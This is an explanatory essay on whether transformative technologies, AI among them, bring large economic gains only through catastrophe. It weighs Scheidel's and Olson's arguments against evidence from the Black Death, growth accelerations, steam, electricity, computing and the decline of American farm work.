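# Large economic gains, upheaval and suffering: what the history of transformative technology shows

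## What the claim says and how much a trillion dollars is

An economic transition is a period, usually decades but sometimes much longer, in which an economy moves from one dominant way of producing to another. Economists and historians have long disagreed about how much such transitions harm the people who live through them. Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will add trillions of dollars to the economy have revived the disagreement. Some people expect gains of that size to come only with war, revolution, financial collapse or mass hardship. Others think economies can absorb them much as they absorb ordinary growth.

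The two largest transitions were the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Farming began roughly 11,500 years ago in south-west Asia, when hunter-gatherers started to sow cereals and keep animals. People in China, Mexico, the Andes and elsewhere later developed it independently, and it took thousands of years to replace foraging across most of the world. The Industrial Revolution, Britain's shift to machines, coal and factories, was far quicker. Historians usually date it from the 1760s to the 1830s or 1840s. Steam power, which drove much of it, is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that firms use across the whole economy and that keeps improving. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, also counts electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies and judges that AI is probably one too.

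### Four claims in one

People who say that great economic gains come through catastrophe may mean any of four things: that great change needs a crisis first to remove what stands in its way, that the change sets off a crisis, that it makes many people suffer whether or not there is a crisis, or that no policy could have prevented that suffering. A crisis, or upheaval, is a breakdown of the existing order, such as a war, a revolution, the collapse of a state, a financial crash or widespread unrest. Suffering means measurable losses to people: lower income, worse health, a shorter life, lost work or coercion.

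Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a war ruins a class of landowners who had blocked the railways, and the railways then spread in peacetime and raise everybody's pay. That change needed a crisis first, but it caused neither a crisis nor any suffering. Or suppose a new industry grows up in quiet times, investors bid its shares far above their worth, and banks fail when the price drops. If the government protects depositors and most people keep their jobs, the new industry has caused an upheaval without needing one first, and few people have suffered much. A machine can also cause suffering without upheaval, by halving the pay of a trade over thirty years while the banks stay open and nobody riots.

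The claim that suffering is unavoidable is about whether other choices could have prevented it, whatever its scale. It can be true when even a generous government could not have compensated a few thousand elderly craftsmen for their losses, and false when a government could have compensated millions of people from a fraction of the gains but chose not to.

The claims also call for different evidence. One clear case of great change without a prior crisis refutes the view that a crisis must come first. To show that a change caused a crisis or suffering, a historian has to estimate what would have happened without it. If wages in a district fell by a tenth while machines arrived and the population doubled, how much of the fall the machines caused depends on how far wages would have fallen without them. Whether the losses were avoidable is the hardest question to settle, and the best evidence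 comes from places that went through similar changes under different laws.

### Gains to the economy and gains to people

Much of the argument depends on the gap between what an economy produces and what its people receive. Output per worker is the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services produced, divided by the number of workers. The real wage is pay measured by what it can buy. Output per worker can rise for decades while real wages barely do, as happened in Britain during the period that the economic historian Robert Allen named Engels' pause.

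The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land, links a country's output to its workers' income. If a country has an output of $30 trillion and a labour share of 58%, its workers receive $17.4 trillion. If output rises to $31 trillion while the labour share falls to 55%, they receive about $17.05 trillion. The country is $1 trillion richer, but its workers as a group are about $350 billion poorer. This can happen without any economic breakdown, and output figures alone would show only the gain.

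Levelling, a fall in inequality of income or wealth, can also happen without growth. For example, a war that destroys rich people's property can narrow the gap between rich and poor while making both poorer.

### A trillion dollars in scale

The size of an economy is usually measured by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces for final use in a year. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts 2026 GDP at just over $128 trillion for the world and $32.64 trillion for the United States. A trillion dollars is therefore about 0.8% of what the world produces in a year and about 3% of what the United States produces. Divided equally, it would come to around $120 for every person in the world, or $2,900 for every American.

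A trillion dollars can also be compared with a year's economic growth. In October the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026 and the American economy by 2.3%, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The world figure weights countries by what money buys locally, which gives fast-growing poorer countries more influence on the average. Converting growth into dollars requires the rate at market exchange rates, which the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) put at 2.6% in April, when its main forecast was also 3.1%. At these rates, the world adds about $3.2 trillion of output in a year and the United States about $730 billion. A trillion dollars is thus less than four months of ordinary growth for the world and about sixteen months for the United States. It is also less than the world lost in 2020, the first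 year of the pandemic, when output fell by 3% at market exchange rates, or about $2.7 trillion.

World output grows by several trillion dollars in a normal year and does not need a catastrophe for each trillion, so the crudest version of the claim is false. If the claim is partly true, it must be about gains that come unusually fast, or that come from replacing one way of producing with another.

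Inflation complicates comparisons between years. In the IMF's April figures, world output in current dollars rises from $118.2 trillion in 2025 to $126.3 trillion in 2026. Only about $3.1 trillion of that $8.1 trillion increase is real growth. The rest comes from higher prices and exchange rate movements, which don't make people better off.

A headline about "a trillion dollars" also leaves open how long the gain lasts. A building boom may raise output by $1 trillion for only one year. A cheaper way of making things raises output permanently, so a gain of $1 trillion a year adds up to $10 trillion over a decade. Even a lasting gain may look small in the growth statistics. If US output took ten years to rise $1 trillion above where it would otherwise have been, annual growth over those years would rise only from 2.3% to about 2.55%. A lasting rise in the growth rate has a much larger effect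 because it compounds. In today's prices, US output would reach about $41 trillion after ten years at 2.3% annual growth and about $45 trillion at 3.3%, and the gap would keep widening.

Some trillion-dollar sums measure revenue or share prices rather than output. When customers pay a software company $100 billion, the money comes out of their budgets, and the economy gains whatever extra they can produce with the software, minus the cost of providing it. Share prices are even less directly tied to output. Fortune reports that on the day of the IMF's October forecast, investors sold AI-related shares across Asia and South Korea's main index closed 5.5% lower. The fall made shareholders poorer but did not reduce what the country's factories had produced.

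### From a cost saving to a gain in output

The gain from a new technology, as a share of output, is roughly the share of output spent on the tasks it affects times the proportion of the cost it saves. For example, if an economy spends $100 billion a year on bookkeeping and a new tool lets firms do the same work for $90 billion, that frees $10 billion worth of people and equipment to make something else. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, takes this rule from a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, and uses it to argue that AI's gains over ten years will be modest.

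By this formula, an invention can produce large savings and still barely change the national figures if it affects only a small share of the economy. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small fraction of the British economy.

The formula works best for small savings. As a task becomes cheap, it takes up less and less of total spending, and the tasks that nobody has managed to improve hold back the rest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a similar argument about research, where steps that resist improvement become bottlenecks. The formula also counts only savings on existing work. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *contra acemoglu on ai*, objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channels, and suggests that wider use of computing in research could by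 itself double the growth rate of productivity. That is a conjecture about AI, but the objection applies to any technology that speeds up invention, because the formula leaves out the value of the later inventions it makes possible.

The inputs need as much care as the formula. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates AI's gains over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%) by an average productivity effect (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%), since the tools cheapen only the labour in each task. The result, coincidentally also 19.9%, is a very large gain. But 175.1% is a productivity gain, and the formula needs a cost saving, which can never exceed 100%. If the 175.1% means that a worker gets that much more done in an hour, what used to take an hour now takes about 22 minutes, a saving of about 64%. Using 64% in the formula reduces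 the estimated gain to about 7%. That figure is somewhat too low, because people buy more of what has become cheap, but most of the difference between the two estimates comes from using a productivity gain instead of a cost saving.

### Two routes to the same $1.8 trillion

In an economy with an output of $30 trillion a year, a little smaller than that of the United States, one technology might save 10% on tasks that cost $18 trillion a year, and another might save 80% on tasks that cost $2.25 trillion. Each saves $1.8 trillion, or 6% of output, so the formula gives the same result for both.

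They are very different for the people doing the work. For simplicity, suppose that all of this spending is pay, each worker costs $120,000 a year, and demand for the work stays the same. Suppose also that careers last forty years, so one worker in forty retires each year, and that the savings arrive over ten years.

| | 10% saving on many tasks | 80% saving on few tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the tasks | $18 trillion | $2.25 trillion |
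| Gain in output | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Workers doing the tasks | 150 million | 18.75 million |
| Jobs' worth of work saved | 15 million | 15 million |
| Retirements over ten years | 37.5 million | 4.7 million |
| Jobs lost beyond retirements | none | 10.3 million |

Both technologies save the same amount of work. Where the saving is spread thinly, firms can achieve it without laying anyone off, by replacing only some of the people who retire. Where it is concentrated, more than half of the workers in the affected trades have to find other work within ten years. This is displacement, the loss of tasks, pay or jobs when a machine takes over work that people did. Greater demand could soften it, but if prices fell in line with costs, buyers would have to buy five times as much of the product to keep everyone in the trade employed, compared with about 11% more where the saving is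 spread thinly.

The $1.8 trillion also depends on what happens to these people, because the formula assumes that the freed labour produces something else. If the 10.3 million find no other work, the economy makes the same goods as before with fewer workers, and most of the supposed gain is income that has passed from the displaced workers to their former employers and customers.

So the size of a gain does not determine how disruptive it is. Speed also matters. If the 80% saving took 32 years to arrive, retirements alone would cover the job cuts, but if it took two, about 14 million people would lose their jobs. The concentration of job losses matters too, by place as well as by occupation, since a town where one trade employs half the workers has few other employers to take them on. Gains can also be concentrated. Fortune reports that 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down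 from 54 in April, and that the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia will shrink this year while the world's output grows.

The kind of technology also matters. If the $2.25 trillion were spent on fuel rather than pay, an 80% saving would put far fewer people out of work. A technology may create new jobs, as the telephone did for operators. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who describe three forces: machines replace workers in some tasks, the savings raise demand for labour elsewhere, and new tasks create work for people. Whether workers as a group gain depends on the balance of these forces, which can differ greatly between two technologies that add the same amount to output.

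## The view that great economic change comes through catastrophe

Some people argue that great economic change needs a crisis because those who do well under existing arrangements can otherwise block it. Landlords, guild masters and protected firms have good reason to resist changes that would take away their position, and often the power to do so. A war or plague that destroys their wealth, or their hold on the government, can give others the chance to make those changes.

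Two books make this case at length. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Walter Scheidel, a historian of ancient Rome at Stanford University, argues that only violent shocks have sharply reduced inequality. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argues that upheaval clears away the interest groups that hold back growth. The essay *Dambisa Moyo considers the far-reaching implications of AI* (2026) offers a looser version, naming disease, war and economic growth as the three forces behind humanity's greatest transformations. Moyo, an economist, lists growth as a separate force, so the essay doesn't imply that growth depends on disease or war.

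### Scheidel's four levellers

In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017), Scheidel argues that stability favours the rich, and that this was as true of Pharaonic Egypt as of Victorian England. He finds that only four kinds of event, which he calls the Four Horsemen, have reversed this pattern on a large scale: mass-mobilisation war, transformative revolution, state collapse and lethal pandemics.

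War narrows inequality when it draws in a whole society. Fighting destroys factories and houses, which belong mostly to the better off. Governments tax high incomes heavily, take control of much of the economy and let inflation erode savings. They also need the cooperation of millions of soldiers and munitions workers, and Scheidel credits the two world wars with speeding up the spread of voting rights, trade unions and the welfare state. In Japan, one of his most dramatic cases, the share of income going to the richest 1% fell from 19.9% to 6.4% between 1938 and 1945. Most wars did not narrow inequality. Conquest often enriched the victors, and Scheidel finds mixed results even for the American Civil War and the Napoleonic Wars. The Napoleonic Wars also squeezed British wages.

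Revolutions that reduce inequality do so by confiscating property. In the twentieth century communists seized land and businesses, redistributed them and often later collectivised them. Scheidel considers the death toll comparable to that of the world wars. The French Revolution killed far fewer people and reduced inequality far less. Most uprisings did not reduce it. Peasant revolts usually failed, and civil wars in developing countries tend to widen the gap between rich and poor.

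When a state collapses, almost everybody loses, but the rich have more to lose. If a landowner with a hundred times a peasant's income loses 90% of it while the peasant loses 20%, the landowner is left with only 12.5 times the peasant's income. Scheidel traces this pattern back some 4,000 years, to the end of Old Kingdom Egypt and of the Akkadian empire in Mesopotamia. He told Stanford's news service that the fall of the Maya and of Chinese dynasties wiped out elites in the same way.

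A plague kills workers and leaves land and buildings standing. Labour becomes scarce, so wages rise and rents fall.

Scheidel also examines peaceful ways of reducing inequality and finds them weak. Land reform has reduced inequality most when violence or the threat of it drove the reform. Financial crises reduce top incomes only briefly, and he sees no convincing evidence that modern economic development narrows inequality by itself. The effects of violent levelling also fade as new states form and populations recover. He does not claim that this pattern is a law of history, and told Stanford that "history does not determine the future."

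### Olson on interest groups

Olson's book is about how much an economy produces, while Scheidel's is about how people divide that output. Olson summarised his book's argument in *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, an article for the magazine Resources. He had also argued, in a 1963 article, that rapid growth can itself destabilise a society.

Lobbies, trade unions and cartels are hard to organise because those who contribute nothing still share the benefits. A tariff, for example, helps every firm in the industry, so each firm would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. Large groups therefore organise only when they find some way to reward members or punish those who stay out, which takes luck and leadership. Olson's favourite example was the young Jimmy Hoffa, later a famous union leader, who organised warehouse workers when a load of ripe strawberries had to be moved on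 a hot day. Once a group exists, its officers have a strong incentive to keep it going, so a society that stays peaceful gradually accumulates more of them.

These groups do damage because they gain from a larger share of output and bear little of the loss when total output falls. Suppose a trade with 1% of the country's people and income wins a tariff that gives its members $1 billion a year and costs the whole economy $10 billion a year. The members bear about 1% of the loss, or $100 million, and come out $900 million ahead. An organisation covering half the country would bear $5 billion of the loss, so it would have no reason to ask for the tariff. Olson compared narrow interest groups to "wrestlers battling over the contents of a china shop". He thought that they also slow the adoption of new technology.

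Olson used the theory to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so quickly after the Second World War while Britain lagged. Dictatorship and foreign occupation had destroyed many interest groups in the defeated countries, whereas Britain had gone longest without invasion or revolution. He expected growth to follow only "after a free and stable legal order is established," as Econlib quotes from the book. Repeated coups would not help, since each one gives new groups a chance to seize favours.

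Olson also compared American states, counting the age of the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War. Heckelman recounts in *Explaining the rain* that older states had more union members, and that states with more union members had slower income growth. Heckelman's review of more than 50 later works found that Olson's theory is "generally but certainly not universally supported".

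The correlations have other possible explanations. The older industrial states of the American north-east were also richer, and poorer regions often catch up by adopting methods that richer ones already use. The war had pushed output in Germany and Japan far below what their skilled workers and engineers could produce, so part of their boom was recovery. Many wartime business networks in both countries survived or soon re-formed, so the occupation disrupted them less than Olson supposed.

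Olson's own examples include peaceful ways to weaken interest groups. When a country or a group of countries creates a wider market, producers outside a guild's territory can undercut it, and lobbies have to organise again on a larger scale. Olson cited the European Common Market and the Zollverein, the customs union that German states formed by treaty in the 1830s. He also cited Japan after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which did involve a short civil war. The Zollverein counts against using Olson to argue that only catastrophe can weaken interest groups, because it opened up the German economy without a war or revolution.

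### The Black Death step by step

The Black Death is the best case for the catastrophe view. Ships from the Crimea brought the plague to Sicily in October 1347, and over the next five years it killed between 30% and 50% of the population of Europe and the Middle East, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of the Black Death* (2022). *Pandemics, places, and populations*, by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, puts the toll for Europe at 40%. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2022), a research review by Jedwab and colleagues, treats the plague as a shock from outside the economy. This makes its effects easier to identify than those of a revolution, which may itself have economic causes.

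At first, harvests rotted and trade broke down. After that, far fewer people shared the same fields, mills and ploughs. Suppose that labour accounts for 60% of the value of output and land and tools for 40%, and that output responds in proportion to those shares. If 40% of the workers die, total output falls by about 26%, because the survivors can still work the best land. Output per survivor rises by about 23%.

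Actual wages in some places rose much more than this. Scheidel told George Eaton, in *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?* (2017), that they doubled or tripled for many workers in western Europe. Repeated outbreaks kept the population low for generations, so labour stayed scarce. The calculation also leaves out the bargaining power that workers gained. A labourer who disliked one lord's terms could often find another lord who badly needed workers.

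Employers tried to hold wages down by law. England's Ordinance of Labourers of 1349 and Statute of Labourers of 1351 ordered workers to accept their pre-plague wages. Officials fined many people, but landlords competing for workers had reason to pay more than the law allowed, and wages rose anyway. Over the following century or so, serfdom, under which peasants owed labour to a lord and could not freely leave, largely disappeared from England and much of western Europe.

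In much of eastern Europe, by contrast, lords tied peasants more tightly to their estates from the fifteenth century onwards, including in Prussia, Poland and Bohemia. The economist Evsey Domar, in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), explained why a shortage of workers can have this effect. When land is plentiful and workers are few, a landowner who lets workers bargain must pay them most of what they produce, so coercion becomes more profitable. Whether lords could impose it depended on politics. The historian Robert Brenner, in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976), argued that western peasants had stronger village organisations with which to resist. Other causes may also have contributed, since the eastern restrictions grew over two centuries in which western demand for eastern grain was also rising.

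The long-run results were just as uneven. Jedwab and colleagues find that the rise in wages and income per head lasted only in some parts of Europe. They link the plague to the later shift of Europe's economic centre towards the north-west, and to Europe's growth relative to Asia and the Middle East. The plague also struck the Middle East, so the deaths alone cannot explain the difference between the two regions.

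### Levelling, growth and the catastrophes that brought neither

Scheidel's thesis is about inequality, though readers often take it as a thesis about economic progress. In Japan, the income share of the richest 1% collapsed at the same time as the economy. By Angus Maddison's historical estimates, output per person roughly halved between 1944 and 1945, and the boom that made Japan rich came later. Even if Scheidel is right that only violence has ever reduced inequality on a large scale, it does not follow that violence is necessary, or even helpful, for growth.

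A fair test must also include catastrophes that did not reduce inequality. The economic historian Guido Alfani (2021) reports that the severe plagues of the seventeenth century did not bring the fall in inequality that followed the Black Death. Some of these outbreaks killed about a third of the people in the regions they struck, including northern Italy in 1629–30, so low mortality cannot explain the difference. *Epidemics, Inequality, and Poverty in Preindustrial and Early Industrial Times* (Alfani 2022) attributes it mainly to the institutions in place when each epidemic began. In 1348, inheritance rules in much of Italy split estates among several heirs, so mass death broke up large fortunes. Wealthy families later adopted legal arrangements that kept their estates whole, so the next great plague did them less financial harm.

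Spain did not fit the pattern even in the fourteenth century. It had plenty of land for its population, so deaths from the plague did not relieve a land shortage. The economic historians Carlos Álvarez-Nogal and Leandro Prados de la Escosura argue in *The Rise and Fall of Spain* (2013) that the plague instead broke up thin trading networks and lowered income per head.

Poverty can fall after an epidemic without anyone becoming better off. Alfani points out that an epidemic can reduce poverty by redistributing income to the poor or by killing them. If 20 people in a village of 100 are poor, and a plague kills 15 of them along with 5 others, the poverty rate drops from 20% to about 6%. Economics Observatory's *How do large-scale pandemics affect inequality?* notes that epidemics before industrialisation usually had a visible effect on poverty even when they had little effect on inequality.

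Daniel Hoyer, a historian who works with large databases of past societies, raises the same problem about Scheidel's whole argument in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account* (2018). He accepts that violent shocks and falling inequality often go together, but finds no systematic check of whether such shocks reliably reduce inequality or whether societies that avoided them stayed unequal. He cites two cases that fit the argument poorly. Portugal became much more equal during the Second World War although it largely escaped the violence, and several Latin American countries became more equal for a time in the 1950s and 1960s. Scheidel replies that inequality in Latin America rose over the longer period from 1938 to 1970, and argues that the world wars and the fear of communism changed policy in countries that did not fight.

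That second reply is plausible, since governments did copy one another's taxes and welfare programmes. It also makes the thesis very hard to refute, because if the world wars influenced every country, no country after 1945 can serve as an example of peaceful levelling. Hoyer suggests that Scheidel's method would also miss a combined effect, in which education, welfare spending, debt relief and democratic reform together produce levelling over decades even though none of them has done so alone.

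### What comes before a growth spurt

Economists can test across many countries whether catastrophe brings growth, as opposed to levelling. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched the records of 110 countries for years between 1957 and 1992 when growth suddenly sped up. They counted an acceleration only if income per person grew by at least 3.5% a year for eight years, grew at least 2 percentage points faster than before, and ended up above its earlier peak. The last condition ruled out countries that were merely recovering from a disaster.

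Hausmann and colleagues found 83 such accelerations in 60 countries. A typical country had about a one in four chance of starting one in any decade, and growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average. They then looked at whether three kinds of event had happened shortly before or at the same time: a change of political regime, economic liberalisation, and an external shock, which in their study meant an unusually large improvement in the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports.

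| Event | Share of accelerations that the event preceded or accompanied | Share of events that an acceleration accompanied or followed |
|---|---|---|
| Political regime change | 50.6% | 13.6% |
| External shock | 27.5% | 5.1% |
| Economic liberalisation | 14.5% | 18.2% |

The first figure in the table supports the catastrophe view less strongly than it appears to, because the measure of regime change covers any large shift towards democracy or autocracy, including peaceful ones, and most regime changes led to no acceleration. In the regressions, a regime change raised the probability of an acceleration by about 5 percentage points. Shifts towards autocracy had a larger effect (about 11 points) than shifts towards democracy (about 3). Shifts in either direction also helped to predict the accelerations that lasted well beyond the first eight years, as did economic reform.

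In the most direct test of the catastrophe view, Hausmann and colleagues examined whether growth took off in the five years after a war ended. They found no statistically significant effect for wars between countries or for civil wars.

Some accelerations followed upheaval and others did not. Indonesia's began in 1967, after the mass killings of 1965–66, and China's in 1978, two years after Mao's death ended the Cultural Revolution. But accelerations also began in Denmark in 1957, Ireland in 1958, the United States in 1961 and Canada in 1962, and none of these countries had just been through a war at home, a revolution or a collapse of the state. All three kinds of event together predicted very little. The model's average predicted chance was 10.1% for the accelerations that did happen, against 6.6% for any country in any year.

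Only 45 of the study's 83 episodes hold up in two newer sets of GDP data, although the link with shifts towards autocracy remains. Eight years of fast growth is also much less than an economic transition, and the data start too late to capture the beginning of the post-war recoveries. Still, if growth usually needed a catastrophe first, accelerations without one would be rare, and they are not. Jones and Olken, in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, likewise found that even very poor countries regularly start to grow fast, and that these take-offs coincide mainly with large, steady increases in international trade.

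A narrower version of the view is that crises make governments adopt reforms they would otherwise avoid. *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Drazen and Easterly, 2001) tests this by comparing countries in extreme trouble with countries in moderate trouble. On two measures, inflation and the black market premium (the gap between the official and the street price of foreign currency), countries with extremely high levels went on to perform better than those with moderately high levels. Extreme numbers tend to drift back towards normal, but that would normally only bring the worst cases closer to the others, not take them past.

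Easterly and Drazen found no such pattern for large budget deficits, large current account deficits (when a country spends more abroad than it earns there) or shrinking income per head. Extreme inflation may differ because it hurts nearly everyone, including the groups that had profited from the policies behind it, and a government can end it fairly quickly by ceasing to print money. A recession has many possible causes, and people disagree about the remedy. Easterly and Drazen note that foreign aid may also explain part of the results. The evidence thus supports the claim for extreme inflation, but gives little reason to expect that a slump will bring reform.

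### Did depression and war make America more productive?

The United States between 1929 and 1950 is a harder case to dismiss. It went through the worst depression in its history and then the Second World War, and came out with a far more productive economy. Economic historians measure this with total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), argues that the Depression and the Second World War both contributed to American economic growth. In his account, the New Deal of the 1930s strengthened unions, which raised wages and shortened working hours, and firms responded by raising output per hour. The war then brought factories almost unlimited orders. The government paid for new plants and machine tools, and firms learned to produce faster. The first Liberty cargo ships took around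 eight months to build, and the average later fell to about six weeks. Gordon argues that firms kept using these methods and equipment to make civilian goods after 1945.

In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), Alexander Field disputes the war's role, arguing that the main advance came before it. He estimates that total factor productivity grew by about 2.3% a year between 1929 and 1941, faster than in the 1920s or the post-war boom. By 1941 private businesses were producing at least a third more than in 1929 with almost no more labour or capital. He attributes this largely to developments that were under way despite the Depression. Governments built a national road network that made trucking cheap, and manufacturers more than doubled their research staff between 1933 and 1940. He also thinks hard times played some role, for example by forcing railways to cut waste.

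In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), Field goes further and argues that the war lowered manufacturing productivity. Factories had to switch to unfamiliar products and then back again, and shortages of rubber and other materials interrupted production. Workers became very good at building bombers and cargo ships, but demand for these fell sharply after 1945. Field attributes the high productivity of the post-war economy mainly to what Americans had already learned by 1941.

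The two accounts partly agree about the 1930s but conflict over the war. Field's dating of the gains is strong evidence against the idea that military production created the post-war boom, since much of the gain came before the United States entered the fighting. But the dating alone can't show what would have happened in the 1930s without the Depression. Research laboratories and road building were already expanding in the 1920s, which suggests that much of the progress would have come anyway, perhaps without a decade of mass unemployment.

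War may also have contributed to growth through inventions whose economic benefits took years to appear. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), Vernon Ruttan traced the history of six technologies, including aircraft, nuclear power, computers and the internet. He concluded that American military spending had sped up all of them, and that some would have arrived much later without it. Most of this spending came during the Cold War, when the threat of war was enough to persuade the government to fund it.

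Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat provide the most careful evidence on this channel in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency that spent more than $500 million on research, including work on radar and penicillin. They compared places and technology fields that received many of its contracts with those that received few. Patenting in the heavily funded group pulled ahead after the war and stayed ahead until at least the 1970s. High-tech employment also grew in the heavily funded places.

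This is good evidence that the war raised later innovation, but the effect came from public money for research, which a government can also spend in peacetime. Ruttan doubted that a government without an enemy would spend on that scale. The record since 1945 partly supports him, because so much American research money came through the military. But medical research is a large exception. The National Institutes of Health took over many of the agency's medical contracts after the war, and Congress later expanded the institutes' budget enormously to help treat disease.

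## The view that technology transforms economies without catastrophe

Opponents of the catastrophe view argue that technology can transform an economy without needing a plague or a war first. They also argue that industrialization was worth the harm it caused, because people were so poor before it and eventually gained so much from it. They add that people often blame machines for hardship that had other causes.

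### Why steam took eighty years

General-purpose technologies spread slowly, and much of the case for peaceful change depends on that. David and Wright (1999) note in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that these technologies have many uses and room for improvement, and that they work best alongside other technologies. A firm that buys an early version therefore gets little from it. The full benefit comes only after engineers improve it, inventors design equipment to go with it, and firms reorganise their work around it.

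James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), British steam engines did not supply as much power as water wheels until 1830. Steam power in a Lancashire textile mill cost about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water was still cheaper for many firms. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour. High-pressure engines later cut this to 5 pounds, but they needed better boilers, so they were not worthwhile in textile mills until the 1840s. By 1870 steam power cost £8 per horsepower a year, and Britain had thirteen times as much of it as in 1830.

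Crafts estimates how much steam added to growth by multiplying the growth in steam power per worker by the share of national income that steam equipment earned. He then adds the resources that firms saved as steam became cheaper. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year both in 1800–30 and in 1870–1910. Steam engines earned only 0.4% of national income in 1800–30 and 2.2% in 1870–1910, so this growth added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the first period and 0.09 in the second.

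The table gives Crafts's combined totals for steam engines and railways, and the estimates he uses for computers and telecoms equipment in the United States.

| Technology and period | Addition to annual growth in labour productivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain, 1850–70 | 0.38 |
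| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing, United States, 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Computing, United States, 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Computing, United States, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The comparison slightly favours computers because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which Crafts estimates adds nearly 0.2 percentage points a year to the computing figures. Even without this adjustment, the estimate for computing in 1974–90 is higher than the one for steam at its peak. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as better ways of organising a factory, and do not show how fast the economy would have grown without the technology.

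### Electricity and computers

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an article on History News Network. Owners had stacked factory floors around one large steam engine because it drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many of them at first used electric motors to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

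The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and finds that energy savings mattered less than the extra output firms got from their workers and equipment. Without overhead shafts, a factory could occupy a single light building, with the machines in the order the work required. It could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

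Owners had little reason to scrap buildings that still worked, so most waited until electricity became cheaper, after about 1914, and they were investing in new plants anyway. David and Wright find that American manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. This growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

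David and Wright attribute this surge only partly to electricity. Industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, largely because the First World War cut off mass immigration from Europe and Congress then kept it low by law. Employers who had to pay more chose their workers more carefully and kept them longer. The war therefore contributed to the surge by making labour scarce, as the Black Death had, although the technology had been developing since the 1880s.

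Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Kishtainy). American labour productivity growth then rose from about 1.4% a year in 1974–90 to 2.4% in 1996–2001, before slowing again in the mid-2000s. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts argues that computers were already making a large contribution before 1995, and that the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon.

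The delay before a new technology raises productivity seems to be getting shorter. Crafts puts it at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and the productivity surge from computing came about 25 years after the first commercial microprocessor went on sale in 1971. That weakens the case for expecting a gentle transition, because when a technology spreads faster, retirements can absorb fewer of the job losses.

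### American farming

American farming changed more completely than almost any other industry, and the country did not collapse. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) reports that agriculture employed 41% of workers in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. Farmers replaced 22 million work animals with about 5 million tractors, and used better seeds, fertilisers and pesticides to grow far more on almost the same land. Families spent a smaller share of their budgets on food, and people who would once have farmed worked in other industries.

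No single crisis drove the move out of farming. The share of Americans living on farms fell in every decade from 1880 to 2000, through booms, slumps and wars. Pardey and Alston (2024) consider the move largely complete by 1980. Since then farm work has stabilised. *U.S. employment in agriculture and support industries, 2001–24* (USDA Economic Research Service) shows that paid jobs rose from 1.07 million in 2010 to 1.18 million in 2024.

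Even at its fastest, the decline was slow compared with a working life. The number of people working in agriculture fell from about 9.5 million in 1940 to about 3.5 million in 1970. If careers last forty years, three quarters of the 1940 workforce would have retired by 1970. Farms could therefore have lost nearly two thirds of their workers without forcing anybody out, as long as few young people took up farming. Many adults did leave farming, but most of them could find other work. By 2002, 93% of farm households had income from outside the farm, and the average farm household earned nearly $8,000 more than the national average. Much of the work of feeding people also moved off the farm. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farmers' lobby, counts about 2.5 million jobs on farms but more than 24 million once it includes food factories, transport, shops and restaurants.

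Crises and public money did play a part. Crop prices fell in the 1920s, and in the Depression farm families were poor even by the standards of the time and had few other jobs to go to. According to Dimitri and colleagues, federal support for farm prices and incomes began with the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933. The Second World War then drew millions of people off the land into the armed forces and war factories. Farmers faced another financial crisis in the 1980s.

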